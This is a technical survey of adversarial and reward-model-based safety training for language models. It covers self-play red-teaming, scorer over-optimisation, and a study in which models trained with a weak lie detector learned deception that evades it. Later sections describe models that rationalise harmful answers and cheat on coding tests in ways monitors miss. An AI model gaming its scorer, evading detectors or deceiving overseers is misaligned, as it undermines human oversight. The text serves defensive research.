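A discriminator learns whatever distinguishes generated text from human text. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, trained one to recognise replies from Google's Smart Reply email system, and it was right 62.5% of the time. It favoured long replies even when they were incoherent, and it ranked "Ya" above "Yes" because Smart Reply overused common words. Kannan and Vinyals found no evidence that models which fool the discriminator more often would also do better with human judges.

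Even a perfect discriminator would not teach safety. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive the ideal score for a discriminator that learns from pairs of replies:

r*(x, y) = log(τ(y|x) / q(y|x)) + c(x)

Here τ(y|x) is the probability that the source of good replies produces reply y to request x, q(y|x) is the probability that the generator produces it, and c(x) is the same for every reply to x. The score therefore measures how much more likely the source is than the generator to produce a given reply.

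In the opening section's example, people followed a certain phrase with an insult 20% of the time. If safety training has reduced the generator's rate to 10%, the ideal discriminator gives the insult a score of log(0.2 / 0.1), or +0.69, and the harmless continuation a score of log(0.8 / 0.9), or −0.12. Training on these scores would push the generator back towards producing the insult 20% of the time.

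Training the discriminator on safety labels removes this problem. A safe reply from the generator now counts as a good example, and an insult from a person counts as a bad one. The correct score no longer depends on how often people write such things, so the generator can become safer than the people it learned from. But these labels take more work to produce, because someone has to judge whether each new reply is safe, whereas a developer always knows which replies came from the generator.

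### Self-RedTeam

Attacker training keeps the safety scorer and makes the prompts harder. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called Self-RedTeam, named after red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a plain request, trying to disguise a harmful one or make a harmless one look suspicious. As defender, it then answers the rewritten request without access to the attacker's reasoning.

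The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Training aims for

min over attackers, max over defenders: average r(a, y)

where a is the attacker's prompt, y is the defender's reply and r is the defender's reward. The guard model WildGuard acts as referee. It decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The table shows the defender's reward if harm and refusal each count for one point. The attacker gets the same number with the opposite sign.

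| Request | Reply | Harm | Refusal | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe reply that isn't a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

As in AlphaAlign, the harmless requests prevent the defender from earning the full reward by refusing everything. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that always refused would average only 1 out of a possible 2. The attacker gets a separate reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, since otherwise it could change this balance.

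These rewards do not encourage careful partial answers. If WildGuard labels the staircase question harmful, a reply that discusses the plot without the method gets a reward of 0, while a flat refusal gets 2. Self-RedTeam therefore trains the model to choose correctly between refusing and answering, a narrower goal than that of OpenAI's safe-completion training.

The game also made models worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, Qwen2.5-14B's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in supervised fine-tuning on the original model's answers restored it to 38.1%.

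### Gains over training the defender alone

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with reinforcement learning that trained the model only as a defender, on a fixed set of prompts. Both versions in the table include the supervised fine-tuning. The first four rows give the share of jailbreaks that produced a harmful reply from Qwen2.5-14B, and the last row gives the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that it answered.

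| Test | Original | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play beat defender-only training on WildJailbreak for all five models, but it did slightly worse on DAN for four of them. The requests that the attacker rewrote also came from WildJailbreak, so the test where self-play did best was the closest to its training data.

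The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of an attacker that learns, because self-play also added 50% more training examples and the defender-only version seems to have trained only on plain requests. Some of the improvement may come from training on disguised requests.

There is better evidence that competition keeps the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender was trained too, through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8%. The first tactic that works against a fixed defender keeps earning reward, whereas a defender that learns to resist it forces the attacker to try others.

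Using one model for both roles halves the memory needed, but the roles can interfere. The Llama-3.1-8B attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacking role. The Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11%.

### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe according to the reward model. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The theorem assumes that an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores at least 0 and a refusal scores 0. The proof is short:

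1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender's average reward to −1.
2. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average at equilibrium is also −1.
3. A defender that always refused would average 0. The equilibrium defender could therefore do better by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

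The guarantee depends on WildGuard's accuracy. If WildGuard classifies a dangerous reply as safe, the defender can give that reply at equilibrium without violating the theorem. Training also gives the attacker no incentive to find such errors, because the attacker gets no reward when WildGuard misses the harm.

The improvement in the tests doesn't seem to come from simple overfitting to one referee. Training Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard gave better results on 8 of 11 safety measures, even though WildGuard still judged the tests that needed a guard model. This comparison can't rule out errors that both guard models make. Other self-play schemes also depend on their referees. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), an external language model rates each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (a complete failure).

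The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but a language model's replies vary. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely 10% of the time, for a reward of −1, and usefully the other 90%, for a reward of 0.5. Its average reward on that prompt is 0.35. If the attacker can already limit the defender's average reward to 0 with other prompts, the attacker gains nothing by using this one, so the occasional unsafe reply can remain at equilibrium.

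With equal weights, the rewards used in training don't quite match the theorem's assumptions. If WildGuard labels a request harmless but the reply harmful, the defender loses a point for harm and gains one for not refusing, for a total of 0, the same as if it had refused. Giving harm more weight than refusal would fix this.

Finally, the researchers acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. In their own tests, the trained models remained far from it. An attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation succeeded for 66% of the harmful behaviours tested on the trained Qwen2.5-14B, down from 76% before training, and for 80% on the trained 7B model, down from 88%.

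### AdvGame's separate attacker

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that a zero-sum game gives the attacker the wrong objective. An attacker that makes the defender produce gibberish wins, because gibberish is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. The attacker can then learn to confuse the defender rather than find realistic weaknesses.

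In AdvGame, a method by Paulus and colleagues, the attacker wins if the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish gets neither response, so the attacker can't win by writing it. The attacker and defender are separate models because the researchers consider a model that can write harmful attacks on request unsafe as a defender.

AdvGame also has its referee, a language model, compare two replies and pick the better one instead of scoring each reply separately. The players learn from these choices. Each player's replies come from a copy whose weights are a moving average of the player's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes.

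The researchers tested each of these choices on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that produced replies GPT-4o judged harmful.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and single-reply scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
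| Full AdvGame, attacker doesn't learn better attacks | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full AdvGame, single-reply scores | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Full AdvGame, no averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it uses separate models and the new attacker's goal. It was safer than Self-RedTeam on all three tests, though only slightly on HarmBench. Comparing replies and averaging the weights made more difference than training the attacker. An attacker that had learned only to produce prompts in the right format gave most of the improvement, but training it beyond that roughly halved harmful replies on WildJailbreak.

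However, an AdvGame run could use 16 H200 chips for up to 48 hours, while a Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four H200s. AdvGame also reduced the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered, from 98.8% to 69.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 100% to 94.4% on Qwen.

AdvGame trains the attacker and defender at the same time. *MAGIC* (2026) instead alternates between them, freezing the attacker while the defender learns. This gives the defender a steady target, but each side may train against an outdated opponent.

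### WaltzRL's cooperative second model

A second model can also help the generator instead of attacking it. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a feedback model alongside a conversation model in a system called WaltzRL. The feedback model labels each draft as unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory. If the draft is unsatisfactory, the feedback model explains what to change, and the conversation model writes a new version.

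The conversation model gets a reward of 1 for a reply that is both safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main reward for the feedback model is the improvement it causes:

improvement = reward for the revised reply − reward for the draft

The feedback model receives a reward of +1 when its advice turns an unsafe draft into a good reply, and −1 when its advice spoils a good draft. It gets this reward only if its labels for the draft match those of a separate language model.

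Both models run in the finished product, so users also benefit from the second one. The table shows the rate of unsafe replies averaged across three tests and the rate of over-refusal averaged across two, all for systems based on Llama-3.1-8B.

| System | Unsafe replies | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a guard-model filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on the conversation model alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
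| Both models, no training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL, only the feedback model trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter made replies safer but increased over-refusal, because it can only block a reply, while the feedback model can prompt the conversation model to improve it. WaltzRL produced fewer unsafe replies than reinforcement learning on the conversation model alone, but reduced over-refusal only slightly more. Part of the safety gain comes from running a second model, so it doesn't show that the conversation model became safer on its own. The feedback model adds little overhead in ordinary use, since it intervened on only 6.7% of general requests.

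WaltzRL takes its training prompts from fixed collections of jailbreaks and harmless requests that look suspicious. Because it has no attacker, it doesn't search for weaknesses that those collections miss. A developer could combine the two approaches by training an attacker against the whole system.

### When to update the scorer

Updating a scorer helps when the generator has learned to exploit its mistakes. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to tell a small model's replies from those of GPT-5-Chat, and trained the small model on the discriminator's scores. When they froze the discriminator, the small model began writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps, far from GPT-5-Chat's style. When they kept updating the discriminator, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

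Both models needed ordinary training before adversarial training began. Skipping this step for the discriminator lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the main test from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 it reached by imitating GPT-5-Chat alone. Skipping it for the generator lowered the score to 49.7. If either model starts far behind the other, the discriminator's scores do little to guide the generator.

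Updating the discriminator can also make training less stable. A discriminator trained only on the newest replies may lose its ability to recognise older failures. Ma and colleagues give the example of a generator that stops inventing facts and starts refusing instead. The discriminator then no longer trains on invented facts, even though the generator could start producing them again. A safety scorer could lose its ability to recognise a dangerous type of answer in the same way.

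To fix this, they fill half of each discriminator batch with the generator's older but still recent replies, while the generator still trains only on its new ones. This also reduces overreactions. Suppose that GPT-5-Chat gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the generator currently does the reverse. An ideal discriminator trained on the newest replies scores A higher than B by log 16, or 2.77. If the generator's older replies were evenly split, mixing them in reduces the gap to 2.01. In the experiments, the discriminator did worse than chance on new replies once instead of six times, and the generator's results improved by one to two percentage points on average.

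WaltzRL's feedback model posed a similar difficulty. As the conversation model improved, it produced fewer bad drafts, and a feedback model trained almost entirely on good drafts can learn to approve everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the feedback model first, with the conversation model frozen. When they then trained both together, they stopped giving the feedback model a separate reward for correct labels. Its accuracy stayed about the same, falling from 71.4% to 70.1% on jailbreaks and rising from 58.3% to 60.6% on harmless requests.

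Updating the evaluator is riskier. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains an evaluator alongside the attacker and defender, on the grounds that a fixed evaluator can't provide reliable long-term safety training. But the evaluator needs a source of correct labels. If it learns mainly from its own judgments, or from those of models that make the same mistakes, an update can reinforce an error instead of correcting it.

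A developer who updates a safety scorer should have people or an independent model label some of the generator's newest replies, and should keep older unsafe replies in the scorer's training data. Each new version of the scorer should also pass a test on a fixed set of human-labelled examples before it is used to give rewards. If fresh labels aren't available, it is safer to leave the scorer frozen and stop training the generator earlier.

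## How models game the scorer, and what limits it

A generator can raise its score by writing better replies or by finding replies that the scorer overrates. Training encourages both, because the algorithm uses only the score. To find out when overrated replies start to dominate, researchers need to measure true quality throughout training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters.

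### Measuring over-optimisation

The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights as a substitute for human judges. They used this model to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised a generator against one small scorer at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. The small scorer's ratings kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

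Two simple formulas fit the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, then

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b · log d)

The original generator's average score is zero. The constants a and b depend on the scorer and differ between the two methods. A larger a means a faster gain at first, and a larger b means an earlier decline.

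For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the results for the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Average quality peaks at about 147 drafts and returns to its starting level at about 24 million. No product would generate that many drafts, and the first 16 bring 90% of the possible gain. But an average can hide rare failures, such as the overrated unsafe replies that became more common with more drafts in the earlier ranking example.

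Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment that went up to 60,000. In that formula, the gold score returns to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Reinforcement learning also moves the generator much further for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method will not suit the other.

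Larger scorers and more labels both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. A generator with 6 billion weights gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the score can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The real share of the gain is

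variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If true quality has a variance of 3 and the scoring error has a variance of 1, replies that score 4 points above the mean are, on average, 3 points better than the mean. The score exaggerates the improvement, but higher-scoring replies are still better on average.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike any in the scorer's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer may learn to reward length. Training then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the score keeps rising after the extra length stops helping. New labels on the generator's latest replies can correct this kind of error.

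### When to stop

In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. At any distance from the original generator, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. The small scorer's rating was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

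To know when to stop training, a developer needs a measurement other than the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching. Its training reward stood at about 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model earned points for searching a lot, giving citations that looked well grounded, and using the right format, even if its answer was wrong. Doubling the maximum length of its output didn't help. These rewards were separate and designed by hand, but a learned safety score that rewards the appearance of care could cause the same problem.

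How far training can safely go also depends on how many labels the scorer learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a formula for this. If the scorer learned from M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the greatest possible gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Always choosing the best of m equally likely replies gives a KL divergence of log m from the original generator, so a KL limit of K allows a choice among about e^K replies. The labels impose a separate limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies and, in this simplified model, give no information about the others. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the original generator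 brings no more real improvement.

To test the formula, the researchers had a reward model with 70 billion weights label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller scorers on them. For each scorer, they found the number of drafts, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true quality. For the smallest scorer, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3%, and M 57.1%. The advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer with the larger scorers.

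By this formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter, and the KL limit should rise by a little more than half. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula by selecting or reweighting existing replies. They did not train a generator or use human labels, so the formula is better for planning than for setting an exact limit.

### Fresh labels between rounds

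A developer can also pause training to label some of the generator's new replies and retrain the scorer, then continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance d, the final gold score is b · d · log k higher than after a single round. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, one long round gives a gold score of 1.2, while four short rounds give 4.0. This estimate assumes that each new scorer starts out as good as the first did, and that the distances covered in each round sum to d.

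Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a generator with 410 million weights, scorers with 70 million and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Before each round, the gold model compared replies that the latest generator had written to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the researchers restarted the generator from its original version each round, the gold score stayed positive at that distance by the fourth. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant of the method they tried.

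Training each new scorer on the labels from all previous rounds worked best. Using only the latest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave lower gold scores.

Restarting from the original generator before each round was also the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the latest generator, it did not recover from its earlier over-optimisation. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, because by then its replies had too little variety for further training to improve them. A developer who discovers gaming should therefore go back to an earlier copy of the generator as well as correct the scorer.

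Fresh labels cost money, and retraining the whole scorer takes computation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method meant to avoid both. R2M adds a small component that lets the scorer use the generator's internal activations as well as the text of its reply. At every training step, R2M updates this component and the scorer's final layer and leaves the rest frozen.

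With Llama-3-8B as the generator, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%, with slightly shorter replies. The scorer's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the activations with random noise removed the benefit, so they seem to carry useful information. But R2M builds its training pairs from the replies the scorer rates highest and lowest, so if the scorer overrates a dangerous reply, the update may strengthen the error. The tests covered general conversation and summaries, so they don't show whether this happens with safety scorers.

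### What gaming looks like

Huang and colleagues list reply length, text formatting, emojis and certain short phrases as features that generators exploit. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for bad replies that leading reward models rate highly. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write replies that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. The disagreement suggests that one of the models is wrong, and the low score makes it more likely that the reply is bad.

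The search found a different fault in each of three reward models that were among the top on RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B could give high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward tolerated nonsense in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave unexpectedly high scores to replies without punctuation.

The researchers paired each of these replies with an ordinary one and asked people and two language models which was better. The table shows how often these judges disagreed with the reward model by preferring the ordinary reply.

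| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

People found the largest reward model almost as easy to mislead as the 70-billion-parameter one. As the 24% in the last column shows, Llama 405B missed most of the errors that people found in the Llama-Nemotron model's ratings, so using a language model to check for gaming may be unreliable.

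Ordinary training exposes such faults more slowly. When the researchers trained a generator for three times as long as they should have, people disagreed with the reward models on only 18% to 24% of its replies. In a similar experiment with a gold reward model, over-trained generators often wrote good replies with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore measures how bad a scorer's errors can be, not how much damage a typical training run will do.

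### Retraining on the scorer's faults

Bukharin and colleagues used the bad replies to improve the scorer. They paired about 1,000 of them with ordinary replies that scored above average, labelled the ordinary reply as better in each pair, and added the pairs to the original training data. They then trained a new scorer from scratch, searched it for faults and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

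With the retrained scorer, a generator improved for two to three times as many steps before it began gaming the scorer. Its best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit is a larger margin for error in deciding when to stop training. The procedure took 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final generator worse, possibly because the bad replies were too similar.

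The improvement barely showed up in public tests. After retraining, the scorer's overall RewardBench score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, while its score on the safety questions fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. A developer who compared the two scorers only on this test would see little reason to retrain.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, applied a similar idea to two datasets of safety preferences. Their method, REFORM, also looks for good replies that the scorer underrates. It takes a model that writes replies known to be good or bad, and uses the scorer to steer that model towards replies the scorer gets wrong. The researchers did this for the 5% of training pairs they expected to influence the scorer most, then retrained the scorer on the corrected examples.

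On average, superficial changes to a reply, such as extra words or misspellings, reduced the new scorer's accuracy less. On unchanged replies, it was about as accurate as before. The method depends on knowing which kind of reply the steered model writes. If steering turns a harmless reply into a harmful one, the correction teaches the scorer something false, so the researchers suggest having people label the new examples where possible.

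### Using several scorers

Combining several scorers can reduce gaming if they make different mistakes. Suppose one scorer overrates a bad reply by 4 points and another rates it correctly. Averaging the scores halves the error, and taking the lower score removes it. Neither method helps if both scorers overrate the reply by 4 points.

Experiments with combined scorers have given mixed results. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the scorers from successive rounds worked no better than using the latest one when each scorer had 70 million weights. With 160 million, averaging and taking the lowest score both came close to the results of pooling all the labels. Running several scorers also takes more memory and computation at every training step.

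Another approach is to penalise replies on which the scorers disagree. Bukharin and colleagues trained two scorers on the same labels in different orders, then measured how their disagreement correlated with the gold score. For ordinary replies, the correlation was only −0.05, so a penalty would mostly have added noise. For replies found with Adv-RM, it was −0.70. Strong disagreement is therefore a good reason to inspect a reply or ask people to label it, but small disagreements are weak evidence of quality either way.

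### Removing a habit after training

Sometimes a developer discovers gaming only after training has ended. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to work out what the generator was really rewarded for by comparing it with the original. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes this possible, because rearranging it gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each request

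If training with β = 0.2 made one reply three times as likely and left another unchanged, the first must have had a reward about 0.22 higher. In practice, Beigi and colleagues train a new model to tell the two generators' replies apart, and use its score to estimate the reward. They break this score into features that people can examine, then look for those that contribute unusually much to known examples of gaming. They then remove or penalise these features in further training.

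The tests of the method covered overlong replies, needless refusals and over-optimisation against a gold reward model. The estimated rewards correlated with the real ones at 0.89 or higher, and the gaming features identified bad replies with over 90% precision. Removing those features reduced gaming and kept other abilities within 3% of their original level. But the method needs examples of the gaming behaviour to start with, so it is better suited to correcting a known problem than to discovering a new one.

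### Training with a lie detector

Deception is especially hard to penalise, because a successful lie looks like a good answer to the person labelling it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied whether using a lie detector to help with the labels makes a model honest or teaches it to tell lies that the detector misses.

The paper introduces a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the incident, while the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if earlier text in the conversation directly contradicts it.

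The detector is a simple classifier that uses the activations in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations, for which they assumed that careful and expensive labelling was available. For the rest, they simulated labellers who like deceptive replies unless the detector exposes them:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Deceptive, and the detector misses it | +2 |
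| Truthful | +1 |
| Deceptive, and the detector catches it | −1 |

The simulation used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these rewards into preferences. By this formula, a labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time, although the paper gives about 5% for the detected lie.

The researchers trained the generator on these preferences using either GRPO, with a reward model trained on the labels, or direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the generator more likely to produce the preferred reply in each existing pair and less likely to produce the other, without a separate reward model or new replies written during training. In both cases, the detector affected only the labels. GPT-4o then judged how often each trained model lied.

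| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate rose abruptly when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. The trained model then lied in more than 85% of its replies, and the detector missed nearly all of these lies. With DPO, the deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy.

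The GRPO models must have learned which lies escape the detector. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie chosen at random earns an average reward of 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, which is higher than the reward of 1 for the truth only if p is below one third. A detector that catches 57% of lies should therefore be enough to deter random lying. It failed because the generator could try many replies and repeat the kinds that scored well. DPO used only one fixed pair of replies per question, so the generator had much less chance to discover those kinds.

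When the researchers trained a more accurate reward model, which predicted the three reward values directly, the generator usually became more deceptive. The rewards favour an undetected lie, and a more accurate reward model is better at recognising one. Retraining the reward model on more of the same labels would not solve this problem. That requires a better detector or different rewards.

The strength of the KL penalty (β) also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, and increasing β brought deception down towards zero. At β = 0.001, the model used the same vague template for every answer. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference. Keeping the model close to an honest reference model can therefore partly make up for a weak detector, but developers of reasoning models often use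 very weak penalties.

A detector set to catch more lies also flags more truthful replies. In this study, the detector could catch about 68% of lies with one false alarm per 1,000 truthful replies, or about 91% with one per 100. Developers may prefer the setting with fewer false alarms, since every alarm requires an expensive check, but that is the one where GRPO can go wrong.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong KL penalty, a training method with little exploration and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. The exact thresholds come from one dataset, simulated labellers and models that were already fairly honest. In real use, the detector would also face kinds of conversation it wasn't trained on. The same risk applies to a guard model that misses unsafe replies that people find helpful.

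### What gaming teaches beyond the task

So far, the generators have learned particular tricks, such as writing longer replies or evading a detector. Reinforcement learning might also teach a more general habit of working out what the scorer rewards. As long as the scorer was accurate, a model that had learned to do this would behave in training like one that had learned to be safe. The two would behave differently where the scorer was wrong, or where the first model concluded that it was not being scored.

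In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether good values taught earlier protect a model against bad rewards. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model, to follow a written constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for breaking the harm rule, but only when a harmful request came in a certain written form. A guard model that consistently missed harm in that form would have a similar effect by accident.

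Without the constitution training, the share of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps and had nearly caught up by 120. Rewarding them for following the constitution on other prompts during the same training slowed the rise further, but they still reached 65%. The share rose about as slowly in a model whose constitution left out the rule on harm, so the rule itself doesn't explain the delay.

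The models trained on the constitution also learned to produce justifications for harmful answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the preceding reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the model without this training. In one case, the reasoning described the object in question as "just a small weapon". A monitor that reads the reasoning could look for such arguments, as long as developers don't also train the model to hide them.

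Most of the damage was in behavior similar to what the training rewarded. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests in plain form, so a test with only plain requests would have missed the change. But they became more likely to take harmful actions in a separate test where they worked as agents.

The researchers got a similar result with programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. On one coding test, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a constitution also learned to cheat. On a different set of written tasks, the models with a constitution cheated only about half as often as the original. But on a second coding test, monitoring models caught a smaller share of their cheating, apparently because they cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot.

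These experiments rewarded bad behaviour deliberately and often, with half of the prompts in the first one using the special form. A real scorer's errors would usually be rarer, so the change might be slower. The results also come from a single model with 20 billion weights. Still, they suggest that earlier safety training gives a developer more time to notice a faulty scorer, though it doesn't make the scorer's faults harmless.

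### Keeping one scorer out of training

A developer needs a second score to notice when the first has become misleading. The two scorers should differ in their training data and, if possible, in the model they come from. Bukharin and colleagues found that bad replies that got high scores from one of the two Nemotron reward models did not get them from the other, and those that got high scores from Skywork's transferred only weakly. A held-out scorer can therefore expose many faults of the one used in training. It can't expose faults that both share, so people should still read some of the replies, especially those with the highest rewards.

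The held-out scorer loses its value if it starts to influence the rewards. In the lie-detector study, nearly all the lies from the GRPO model trained with the weaker detector scored below the detector's threshold. Many of those lies still scored higher than truthful replies, so a lower threshold could have caught some of them, but with more false alarms. A developer who relied on the original threshold would have concluded that the model was honest.

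Using the held-out scorer to choose when to stop training also puts very little optimization pressure on it. Picking the best of 20 saved copies of the generator is like best-of-n with n = 20, whereas reinforcement learning optimizes against the training scorer over thousands of replies. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score falls, the developer should return to a copy saved before the scores diverged and correct the training scorer before continuing.

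## Checking whether the trained model is safer

Training against a scorer leaves the unsafe replies that the scorer misses, so the same scorer can't be used to confirm that the trained model is safe. In the earlier example with 100 replies, a generator that learned to write only replies the scorer accepts would get a perfect result from it, although 6.6% of the generator's replies would still be unsafe.

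A developer can run six checks instead, each on both the original generator and the trained one:

1. Score the replies with a judge that played no part in training.
2. Have people rate a sample, including replies that the judge passed.
3. Count refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.
4. Try adversarial prompts, including attacks spread over several turns.
5. Test general ability.
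6. Repeat the safety tests with any output filter switched off.

Human ratings come early because most of the later tests also rely on an automatic judge.

### Choosing an outside judge

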